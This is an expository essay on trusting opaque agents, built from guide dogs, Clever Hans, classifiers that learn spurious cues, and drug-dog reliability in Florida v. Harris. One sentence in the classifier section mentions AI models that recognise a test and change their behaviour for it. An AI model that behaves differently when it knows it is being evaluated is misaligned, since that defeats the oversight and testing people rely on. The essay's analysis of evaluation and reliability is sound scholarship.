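# Trusting agents whose minds cannot be inspected and understanding machines from their design

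## Relying on a record and understanding a mechanism

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed, for example that a bridge will hold or that a doctor will choose the right drug. That expectation can be based on a record, meaning the successes and failures people have observed in tests or in use, or on knowledge of a mechanism, meaning the parts and steps inside a system that produce its behaviour. Most everyday reliance mixes the two. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers train systems on data and can often measure how well a system performs without being able to explain how it does so.

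The most common type of automatic control for a single lift registers every call from the car and the landings, then stops the car at those floors in floor order, regardless of the order in which people pressed the buttons. An engineer who knows this rule can explain why the car stopped at the third floor on its way to the sixth, and can work out what it will do with a combination of calls that nobody has ever made.

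A guide dog also stops where it should, because trainers teach it to sit at kerbs and to halt for an approaching vehicle. Its owner cannot name the steps in the dog's brain between reaching a kerb and stopping, but has a long record of the dog stopping at kerbs. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 guide dog owners in the United Kingdom for *She's a dog at the end of the day*, and the owners praised safe behaviour in traffic most. One owner had twice told the dog to go forward on a main road, and it refused both times. The owner attributed this to a car that was signalling a turn.

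Guide dog schools teach this kind of refusal on purpose. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page by the American school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command to go when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run the lights, and stays put if crossing is unsafe. The handler therefore decides when to cross and relies on the dog only to veto an unsafe crossing. The Better Health Channel, a health website of the Australian state of Victoria, cites a British study in which 92 per cent of respondents believed that the dog makes the decision.

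### Reliance and trust

Guide dog owners speak of trust as readily as of reliance, and ordinary English hardly separates the words. Most philosophers do separate them, following Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Mere reliance may depend on the other person's habits, fear, or any motive compatible with ill will.

Baier's test for trust is whether a failure could be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no reason to feel let down, since he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* makes the same point with a colleague who happens to walk past an office door every day at five minutes to noon. If the colleague doesn't appear one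 day, the person inside may be late for class but cannot reasonably blame anyone. If the colleague had promised to knock, failing to appear would be a betrayal.

Trust therefore requires more than strong reliance. It also requires some further attitude that makes betrayal possible, and philosophers still dispute what that attitude is. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust," and imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. They still have to eat, so they keep buying food and count on security guards to frighten poisoners off.

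By this test, passengers rely on a lift but do not trust it, though they may well trust the firm that inspects it. A guide dog is a harder case because it lives with its owner and is attached to them, yet has promised nothing. One owner told Craigon and colleagues about a dog that stole socks, and said that one has to stand back and think "she's a dog at the end of the day". The owner seems to be taking back an accusation of betrayal because the dog could not have understood it.

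Nguyen thinks Baier's followers draw the line between trust and reliance in the wrong place. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and people who have lived through an earthquake talk of no longer trusting the ground. When the rope or the ground gives way, they feel something sharper than disappointment. Nguyen argues that this is because people can stop questioning whether an object will do its job and let it become part of their own activity, so that its failure feels like the failure of their own hands or memory. Nguyen presents this as a second form of trust, alongside trust between people, and does not suggest that ropes deserve moral blame.

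Whether a climber has good reason to hang from a rope is a separate question from whether the climber can feel betrayed by it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, makes this distinction for scientific instruments and reconstructs the usual view of when scientists may rely on instruments they do not understand. Somebody trustworthy must understand how the instrument works and take responsibility for it. Similarly, hardly any lift passengers know the control rule. They rely on their own record of uneventful rides and on the assurance that an engineer knows the rule and will answer for the machine. For most users, then, relying on a mechanism involves trusting the people who understand it. Koskinen worries that AI leaves a gap in this arrangement, because scientists now depend on applications whose route to a result no human being can fully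 grasp.

### Two kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Koskinen uses the definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gives in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

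Both definitions are relative to a particular person. The lift is opaque to a passenger but not to the engineer, and the passenger could learn how it works in an afternoon. A large computer simulation would remain opaque however long someone studied it. Each operation is elementary, and a programmer can print any intermediate value, but the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand the whole process in practice.

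Even a complete trace might not help a reader understand a system. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, in which a reader would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature. Understanding the water requires a shorter description at the right level. Humphreys also concedes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations, the opacity between model and application would disappear. This suggests that even "essential" opacity depends partly on the method of calculation, and that a better method could remove it.

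The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, describes an obstacle that a shorter description would not remove. He starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, emitting high-pitched shrieks and locating objects from the echoes. No human sense works this way. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but that is imagining what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, because people can draw only on human experience. Only someone who can take up the bat's point of view, or one sufficiently like it, can understand the facts about its experience.

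Human scientists face no comparable barrier in studying the bat's brain, and Nagel adds that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than people ever will. So an investigator could know all of the bat's physiology and still lack its perspective. Nagel treats understanding another's experience as a matter of degree, and says it is only partial even between two people. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of vocal clicks or cane taps, and a person who knew what that was like might form a rough idea of a bat's sonar.

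Nagel's argument is only about what experience is like from the inside. An agent's perspective in the wider sense also includes what it perceives, believes and wants, and outsiders can infer much of that. Nagel agrees that people can ascribe pain, fear and hunger to bats from their structure and behaviour. Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues (2025) interviewed six people in Denmark who had recently received their first guide dog for *Many Pros and a Little Cons*. One explained that the dog, Karla, guides her owner off the train and to the station stairs because a treat is waiting there. The owner can rely on this without knowing what the treat tastes like to a Labrador, as long as the owner is right that Karla wants it.

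A dog is opaque both because its nervous system is too intricate to follow and because people cannot fully share its point of view. A weather simulation is opaque only because it has many steps.

### Dennett's three stances

Karla's owner predicts a dog's behaviour from its desires, while the lift engineer predicts a machine's behaviour from its design. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared these strategies in *Intentional Systems* (1971) by asking how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move.

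A player who took the physical stance would apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. People reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a computer that doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in. It is also the only stance that lets anyone predict a malfunction.

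From the design stance, the player would ignore the machine's physics and predict its behavior by following its program. The method works at several levels, since the smallest parts considered may be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. At every level, the prediction assumes that each part does its job. If a part fails, the prediction fails too, and the player can't foresee this from the design alone.

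Dennett held that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance. The program was not secret, but to predict its moves, a player with the full listing would still have had to carry out its instructions by hand, which is the work the computer was built to do.

So the player stops trying to predict the move from the program and asks what a good chess player would do in the machine's place. In this approach, called the intentional stance, the player credits the machine with goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and with information, such as the position on the board and perhaps the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. Then the player works out the most rational move. The method assumes that the machine functions as designed and that the design is good, so the player can't use it to foresee a flaw that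 makes the program blunder in one odd position. The prediction also goes wrong if the player misjudges the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the player is worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last limit is serious, because anyone who could always find the machine's best move would play as well as the machine.

Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. Whether the computer "really" has beliefs doesn't affect the prediction, since the calculation is the same whatever we call them. The intentional stance also works for animals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another can predict which way the mouse will go, without knowing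 anything about mazes or how the mouse was trained.

Dennett argues that people can assume a mouse will act sensibly because natural selection weeds out creatures that respond badly to common events. They can assume the same of a chess computer because its programmers were skilled. The intentional stance is only as good as the reason for thinking that the system has the goals in question and pursues them competently.

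Dennett notes in passing that when somebody behaves unexpectedly, observers first revise their view of what the person knew or wanted (he must not have heard) and only later doubt that the person is rational. This is sensible among friends, but it makes failures easy to explain away. Craigon and colleagues interviewed some owners whose dogs were unpredictable in traffic, and these owners said the dog was scared, distracted or close to home. Any of these explanations may be true, but an explanation found after the event does little to help the owner predict what the dog will do at the next crossing.

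Dennett's designers at least wrote the program that they could no longer follow. Two decades earlier, Alan Turing (1950) had considered machines that learn. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of writing out an adult mind by hand. Turing expected that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. The article also allows for machines that engineers get to work by largely experimental methods and cannot satisfactorily describe.

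The chess programmers had a design and stopped understanding it as it grew, whereas nobody ever wrote down the part of Turing's machine that comes from its education. The teacher has to rely mostly on the pupil's record. Nguyen cites machine-learning algorithms as a present-day example of artefacts whose builders do not understand their inner workings.

### What each kind of reliance assumes

A record of a system's past behaviour supports a prediction only if the system is still the same one, the new situations resemble the old ones, and the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched.

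Nguyen's climbers face the question of sameness whenever they take out an old rope. The answer depends on what that particular rope has been through, not on the manufacturer's good intentions. Dogs and their handlers change too. Glintborg and colleagues cite a New Zealand study of 118 guide dogs, 36 per cent of which were returned before retirement age. Common reasons included the handler's health and changes in lifestyle as well as trouble with behaviour or training, so this is not a failure rate for the dogs. Even so, a good record at the end of training does not guarantee a full working life. Software can change completely without any visible sign, because an update may replace the program and keep its name.

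Karla's owner has many similar trips to rely on, having gone to the station 30,000 times by the owner's own generous count. On other routes, there are fewer past trips to rely on. In *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, an interview study, the drawback of guide dogs that visually impaired participants mentioned most often was that a dog can get lost and lead its owner the wrong way.

A few of the dogs in the British interviews stole or chewed things when left alone, and owners said they would have to catch the dog in the act to correct this. The dog need not be cunning to behave this way, since it may simply have learned that scolding happens only when somebody is in the room. If so, its good behavior while the owner is home is poor evidence of how it will behave alone, no matter how many evenings the owner is there to watch.

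Knowing how a machine works supports a prediction only if the description is right, the machine was built to match it, and the surroundings are as assumed. The lift engineer's diagram may show an earlier version of the controller. Even if the diagram is correct, an installer may have crossed two wires, or a contact may have worn out. Or the wiring may match the diagram, but the bottom of the shaft may be flooded. An engineer can check for each of these problems, but not by reasoning more carefully from the diagram.

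In practice, each kind of knowledge depends on the other. Engineers know that a relay will close reliably because a great many relays have been tested, so their understanding of the lift rests on records of its parts. That understanding lets them work out how combinations nobody has tried will behave. People who rely on a record, in turn, need some idea of what produced it, because otherwise they can't tell which new situations resemble the old ones. Suppose a guide dog has stopped at a thousand kerbs. If it was responding to the drop in level, a crossing where pavement and road are flush is a new situation. If it was responding to the noise of traffic, it may fail to stop on a quiet street when a silent electric car is coming. And if it was responding to a slight tightening of its owner's hand on the harness, it may not have been detecting kerbs at all.

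## Clever Hans: right answers by the wrong method

In 1904, visitors to a courtyard in the north of Berlin could ask a horse called Hans arithmetic questions. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a number chart, much as a primary school teaches children. Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14, according to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), in which the Berlin psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained what the horse was really doing.

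Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered strangers too. Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist who had travelled in Africa, arrived as a sceptic and found that Hans gave him correct answers while von Osten was away. After that, anyone who believed there was fraud had to believe Schillings was part of it.

### What the commission established

Thirteen people investigated the horse that September, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, head of the university's Psychological Institute. They asked only whether the questioner was helping Hans on purpose. While von Osten asked his questions, one member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand. Paul Busch, the circus manager, watched his behaviour as a whole because Busch knew the most about trick training. Nobody saw a signal, and the commission's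 report ruled out both tricks and "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar".

Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had not said so. Stumpf explains in the introduction to Pfungst's book that Busch would have noticed the signals trainers normally use, whether von Osten gave them deliberately or not, so any signals had to be of an unknown kind. Stumpf was thinking of a faint whisper through the nose rather than movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see something a circus manager had missed.

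The commission tried keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and asked for a calculation with it. In five trials, Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that some bystanders still had the number in mind and that Hans was responding to one of them.

### Questioners who did not know the answer

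Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the detailed experiments from 13 October to 29 November 1904. He set up a large canvas tent in the courtyard to keep out onlookers and prevent interruptions. He also needed questioners other than von Osten, the horse's owner. About forty people got at least some answers from Hans, but only von Osten and Schillings got them reliably, so Pfungst befriended the horse until it answered him just as readily. He could then do most of the questioning himself.

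Pfungst's main tool was the blind test, in which the people present do not know the right answer and so cannot give it away. He held up number cards so that only Hans could see them, and Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the problems and both men knew the answer, he got 29 of 31.

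Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial within a session, so fatigue or bad temper in the horse could not explain the difference. He also learned that keeping the questioner ignorant was not always enough. Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his groom, who was standing by, knew the answers for those four. For more distant dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost". Most bystanders had no such influence. When about twenty spectators knew the answers but Pfungst, the questioner, did not, Hans solved 2 of 21 problems.

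Blind tests have a great advantage over the commission's method because they remove every signal that depends on knowing the answer, including ones nobody has thought of. Busch could rule out only the signals he was able to see. Blind tests also matter with police dogs, whose handlers may give away where they expect to find drugs.

Von Osten replied that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and began to play the fool. Dennett's account makes this kind of explanation easy to give, since we can still call the horse intelligent if we change what we assume he wanted. The explanation also fits the blind tests as well as a hidden signal does. To decide between the two, Pfungst needed Hans to fail with a questioner who knew the answer.

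### The blinders

Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood to the right, where Hans could hear him but not see him, and asked for a number. The questioner then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans answered 50 of 56 problems correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. In another 11 trials, which Pfungst counted separately, Hans strained so hard to look round that the experimenters could not tell whether he had seen the questioner.

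In an earlier series, von Osten had supplied blinders that were too small, and 39 of the 108 trials fell into that third category, the doubtful ones. Hans was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials, and von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had seen nobody. On that count, Hans would have answered about half the problems without seeing his questioner, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could still answer in blinders.

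Sound turned out to be unimportant. Pfungst got correct answers without speaking the question at all, and shouts of "Wrong!" seldom interrupted the tapping.

### A slight movement of the head

By then Pfungst had seen that Hans was watching his questioners' movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked slightly upwards, and he drew his foot back. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Unknowingly signalling the answer to an agent is called cueing. Pfungst estimated von Osten's jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre, although the brim of his hat made it look somewhat larger. Hans responded accurately from up to three and a half metres away, but never from beyond four and a half.

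The jerk came from a release of tension. Pfungst noticed that his own head and neck tensed as the taps approached the expected number and relaxed when Hans reached it. He had to will the horse to reach the number, because simply wishing for it was not enough. Once, when he wanted 10 taps and concentrated only weakly, Hans gave 13 and then 12. Pfungst concentrated harder and got 8, then got 10 with an effort in between.

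This also explained mistakes that admirers had blamed on the horse's character. Hans was often wrong by a single tap because people relaxed slightly too early or too late. He had unusual trouble with the number one, which would be odd if he could do fractions but makes sense if people find it hard to relax when they have only just begun to concentrate.

To find out whether the movement was peculiar to the people around Hans, Pfungst took the horse's place. In the laboratory, 25 people, some as young as five or six, took turns to stand on his right and think hard of a number. He tapped with his right hand until he believed he had seen a signal to stop. All but two made the same involuntary movements as Hans's questioners, and none worked out what he was watching. With the better subjects, he could tell whether they had reached five by adding two to three or three to two. He then attached levers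 to the heads of four subjects and recorded an average jerk of one millimetre. He reacted to it in about three tenths of a second, which was also his estimate of Hans's reaction time.

### Whether false cues produced false answers

Pfungst's book describes how he made Hans answer wrongly by cueing him on purpose, though some critics object that he never did this. He told Hans to tap 13 and stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four and did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. He reports 26 such trials with similar results. Without them there would be a serious gap in the evidence, because a horse that could add might also happen to stop when its questioner relaxed.

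Von Osten had unwittingly run the same experiment. He told Hans to count to seven, announced that he would stand up straight at five, and did so. Hans stopped at five in all five trials. Von Osten thought this was a whim he might still cure.

The false-cue and blinder experiments together refute his theory about ignorant questioners. In both, the questioner knew the right answer, so Hans had no ignorance to detect, and he still answered wrong.

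### What the record was worth

Von Osten kept exhibiting Hans after Stumpf published the findings in December 1904, and the horse kept solving problems in front of large audiences. Stumpf writes that spectators who had learned which movements to look for left insisting that the movements did not explain the horse's answers. Hans's record of correct answers was real, and anyone who used it to predict that he would succeed at the next exhibition would have been right.

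Hans would have been no help to a shopkeeper who needed to add up a column of figures. People need a calculator when they do not know the answer, and in that situation Hans had nothing to go on. His hundreds of successes all came when somebody he could see already knew the answer, or at least thought they did.

Pfungst's account of how Hans learned this is a plausible reconstruction. Von Osten rewarded correct totals with bread and carrots. The pins, balls and words changed from one problem to the next, but the small movement at the end stayed the same, so Hans learned to respond to the movement. On this account von Osten was not a fraud, and Pfungst notes that he turned down large offers from variety theatres. He had rewarded something other than what he meant to teach, and he had no way of noticing because the two always occurred together in his lessons.

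Pfungst discovered all this without dissecting Hans, which would have missed the half of the mechanism that was in the questioner. He varied who knew the answer, whom Hans could see and when the questioner's head moved, and observed how the tapping changed. This gave him a rough description of the mechanism, though he could only guess that something in Hans's retina or brain made him so good at seeing small movements. The description was still good enough to predict when Hans would fail, which years of successful exhibitions had not made possible.

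### Classifiers that use the wrong part of the picture

A machine can pick up an irrelevant cue in training even when no person is there to give it. An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures to name what a picture shows. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers that had done very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used an older statistical technique called Fisher vectors.

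For each picture, the researchers worked backwards through the classifier's calculation and divided the final score among the picture's pixels. When the neural network recognised a horse, the largest shares fell on the horse and its rider, but for the older classifier they fell on the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags distinguished horse pictures from the others.

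Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the suspected cue, as Pfungst had done. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Testing had not revealed this problem, and the classifier had scored well, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. The classifier was not changing its behaviour for the test, as AI models that can recognise a test might.

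The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and it had learned to identify some aeroplanes by the padding, which looked smooth and blue when the picture was mostly sky. People who inspected the pixel maps by eye had missed this, and it was found only when a program sorted the maps into groups. Changing the padding then changed the network's answers.

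*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that very large models trained on varied data still pick up irrelevant features, and warns that pixel maps can miss some of them. A more direct check is to remove the object from the image. For *Corner Cases* (2025), researchers painted the main object out of photographs and ran a widely used classifier on the results. For some categories, including snorkels, gondolas and volleyballs, the classifier still often gave the right label. This shows that the background was enough in those cases, but not that the classifier ignores the object when it is present.

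*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes the same check applied in medicine. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some programs for detecting COVID-19 did just as well as before. Hans failed when he could not see his questioner, whereas the problem with these programs showed in their continued success, since they must have been recognising a lung disease from something outside the lungs.

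## Drug-detection dogs in court

Police in the United States may search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect contraband or evidence of a crime inside. An alert by a trained drug dog can provide probable cause. The dog sniffs around the outside of the car and, if it smells a drug it was trained to detect, signals by sitting, scratching or barking, for example, and its handler reports the alert. Nobody can cross-examine the dog, so courts have had to decide what evidence shows that its alerts are reliable. The leading case is *Florida v. Harris*, which the US Supreme Court decided in February 2013.

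### Two alerts at the same door handle

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. According to the Court's opinion, Harris was shaking and breathing fast, had an open can of beer beside him and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked Aldo, a German shepherd, around it. Aldo had learned to detect five drugs, including methamphetamine and marijuana, and he alerted at the driver's door handle.

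Wheetley found none of the five drugs, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other supplies for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made the drug at home and used it every few days. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley searched and found nothing of interest.

Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the first search. Wheetley testified that Harris had probably left the odour of methamphetamine on the handle. He also described Aldo's training. Aldo had taken a 120-hour course with another handler in 2004 and received a one-year certificate from a private company, but the certificate had lapsed by the time of the stop. Aldo and Wheetley later took a 40-hour refresher course together and practised for four hours a week. Wheetley hid drugs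 in some vehicles or buildings and left others empty, and the training logs showed that Aldo always found the drugs.

In the field, Wheetley recorded only the alerts that led to arrests, so nobody could use his records to calculate how often Aldo alerted to a car with no drugs in it.

The trial court accepted the alert as probable cause, but the Florida Supreme Court did not. It ruled in 2011 that the state must always produce a dog's field records, including the alerts after which police found nothing, along with evidence about the training of both dog and handler. The judges thought field records could reveal whether a handler was cueing the dog, knowingly or not, and whether the dog responded to odours that remained after the drugs were gone.

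### Why the Court preferred controlled tests

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause depends on all the circumstances together, so one missing document cannot rule it out. The Court had already held that when judging a human informant's tip, strong evidence of one kind can make up for a gap in another, and she saw no reason to apply a more rigid checklist to dogs. She also questioned how a rookie dog could pass Florida's test.

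Kagan also thought field records were poor evidence of a dog's accuracy. If a dog fails to alert at a car containing drugs, the officer usually doesn't search it, so nobody discovers the miss. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be too well hidden or may have left a smell behind. Kagan cited a police-dog manual's example of four skiers who smoke marijuana in a parked car and then go up the mountain. A dog that alerts at the car five minutes later has responded correctly to the smell. In a controlled test, the people who set it up know where the drugs are, so they can count both misses and false alerts.

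She concluded that a court may presume a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same applies if the dog has recently succeeded in a training programme that tests it.

Nobody had to explain how Aldo smells or how he decides to alert. But Kagan did rely on one claim about the mechanism, that a detection dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug". This claim makes Aldo's second alert look reasonable rather than mistaken, since Harris made methamphetamine and had presumably left its odor on his door handle.

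The claim is plausible, but a controlled test with clean, empty cars can only measure how often a dog alerts when there is no drug odour. An officer deciding whether to search also needs to know how many cars on the road smell of drugs that are no longer there. Kagan answered that probable cause requires only a fair probability of finding drugs or other evidence of a drug crime, but whether the probability is fair depends partly on how common cars with residual odour are. A handler can also blame residual odour after any empty search, and one who always accepts that explanation will never record a false alert.

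The ruling lets defendants challenge all this evidence. They can argue that a certification programme was too lax, ask how the dog and handler performed in it, call their own experts and bring up the dog's history in the field. Even if the dog is generally reliable, they can argue that the officer cued it in their case.

Harris did not challenge Aldo's training in the trial court and raised the lack of blind testing only before the Supreme Court, which was too late. The lack of blind testing might have been his best argument. Wheetley himself hid the drugs for the weekly exercises, so he knew where Aldo should alert, and Clever Hans had also been almost perfect when his questioner knew the answer.

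### Handlers who expected to find something

By the time of the ruling, Lisa Lit, a former detection-dog handler, had tested whether handlers' beliefs affect where dogs alert. For *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011), 18 certified drug and explosives teams searched four rooms in a church. According to UC Davis (2011), where Lit worked, the researchers told handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of them. None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had only red paper, one had only decoys (hidden sausages and tennis balls) to distract the dogs, one had paper at the location of the decoys, and one had neither paper nor decoys.

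Each team searched every room twice, and handlers reported 225 alerts, all of which the researchers counted as wrong. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but in the rooms with red paper, the alerts were concentrated at the paper, which drew more of them than the sausages and tennis balls did. This is good evidence that the handlers' beliefs influenced where the alerts occurred.

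The experiment can't show how they did so. A handler may have paused or looked at the paper, prompting the dog to alert, or the dog may only have sniffed there and the handler mistook this for an alert. Observers wrote down the alerts that handlers called, but nobody filmed the searches, and Lit said researchers should repeat the study with video. Either way, the result would be the same for a driver, because the dog would appear to provide independent support for the handler's suspicion.

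The total number of alerts is harder to interpret. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) reports that teams alerted in 85 per cent of the searches and that only one team never alerted. But the researchers had told every handler to expect scents, so there was no comparison group of handlers who expected none. The 85 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often dogs falsely alert at the roadside, or how many false alerts the handlers' expectations caused.

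Many handlers and trainers denounced the study. NPR reports that they felt the researchers had tricked them, and that Lit could not get their cooperation for further research. She called the study "a real career-ender". Ensminger, who has written a book on police dogs, and Papet, who tests and trains dog teams, objected that the rooms might have contained some odour. To convince handlers that there were scents to find, an experimenter had carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room and put them down briefly by the door. The study included no rooms that the bags had never entered. Some handlers also suggested that dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had left saliva.

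Lit and her colleagues replied that no dog had alerted around the door where the bags had been, and that saliva would not explain the difference between marked and unmarked rooms. Their reply is persuasive about the location of the alerts, because contamination would not have concentrated them at pieces of red paper. Contamination could still have increased the total number of alerts.

Ensminger and Papet also argued that the experiment was more like telling a handler that a suspect under surveillance had left a pound of marijuana in a particular car than like most traffic stops. An officer who merely finds a driver suspicious less strongly expects to find drugs. This reasonably limits the result, but they still thought handlers should take it as a warning. If a handler passes a hunch on to the dog, they wrote, the alert does not independently support the hunch.

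### Searches of an empty area

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) reports an experiment that gave some handlers accurate information instead of misleading them. The researchers tested 20 professional teams, whose dogs detected drugs, explosives, bed bugs or fire accelerants, and 39 sport teams, whose dogs searched for birch oil. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and did not tell the rest how many targets there were.

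In the empty area, 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams gave false alerts. Knowing the number of targets did not detectably change these rates.

That does not contradict Lit's result, because the experiment hardly tested the effect of belief. When handlers later reported how strongly they had expected a target in the third area, the two groups gave similar answers. Only half the professional teams had found the first target and 65 per cent the second, so a handler who knew there were two and had missed one might have thought it was still to come. With just ten professional teams in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

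Eight of the sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were no others, yet two of the eight still called a false alert in the empty area.

Unlike Lit, DeChant and her colleagues filmed the searches. When sport handlers didn't know the number of targets, their dogs looked back at them about three times as often in the empty area, and the teams searched for over a minute longer. The information therefore changed how sport teams searched, but not their rate of false alerts. The videos also showed that when professional teams missed a target, the dog had sniffed at it for about nine and a half seconds longer than at a comparable spot. Some of these dogs may have smelled the target without giving a signal their handler could recognise.

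Lit's experiment is evidence that a handler's false belief about a location can affect where alerts occur. DeChant and colleagues show that false alerts can be common in an empty area even when nobody has misled the handlers. Neither experiment measured how often drug dogs falsely alert at cars.

### How often an alert is right

Even with an accurate figure for false alerts, an officer would not know how likely a particular alert is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, here the proportion of cars the dog sniffs that contain drugs.

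Suppose a dog alerts at 90 per cent of cars with drugs and 10 per cent of cars without them. If 1 car in 100 has drugs, then 10 cars in 1,000 have them and 990 don't. The dog alerts at 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990, so 9 of its 108 alerts are right, or about 8 per cent. If 1 car in 4 has drugs, the same dog gives 225 correct alerts and 75 false ones in 1,000 cars, so 75 per cent of its alerts are right.

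In general, if *p* is the proportion of cars with drugs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the proportion of alerts that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, call this proportion the positive predictive value. They suggest using it for open searches, where nobody can count the places where a dog could have falsely alerted but didn't. Estimates of it from field records are uncertain because of residual odour and well-hidden drugs.

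The figures of 90 and 10 per cent are demanding. They match the pass mark in an American national standard for explosives dogs, which requires at least 90 per cent correct alerts and less than 10 per cent false ones. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of working teams against this standard. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day passed. The best team had 88 per cent correct alerts and 6 per cent false ones. Some of the explosives were hard to obtain for training, which may explain part of the result.

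The same study partly supports Kagan's preference for controlled tests. Teams that did well on the standard test also tended to do well in more realistic, though still staged, scenarios. But unfamiliar details could greatly affect performance. At one site, where the researchers had taped the parcels shut, teams found one of the explosives 5 per cent of the time on the first day and 67 per cent on the second. Many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes.

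Police can raise the base rate, the share of sniffed cars that contain drugs, by using dogs only on cars they already suspect. This makes alerts more reliable if the dog responds only to odour. If it also responds to its handler's suspicion, false alerts will become more common in these cars. Suppose that 1 suspicious car in 4 contains drugs and that the dog alerts to 90 per cent of those. If it also alerts to 10 per cent of the suspicious cars without drugs, 75 per cent of its alerts are correct. If the handler's suspicion raises that false-alert rate to 40 per cent, only 43 per cent are correct.

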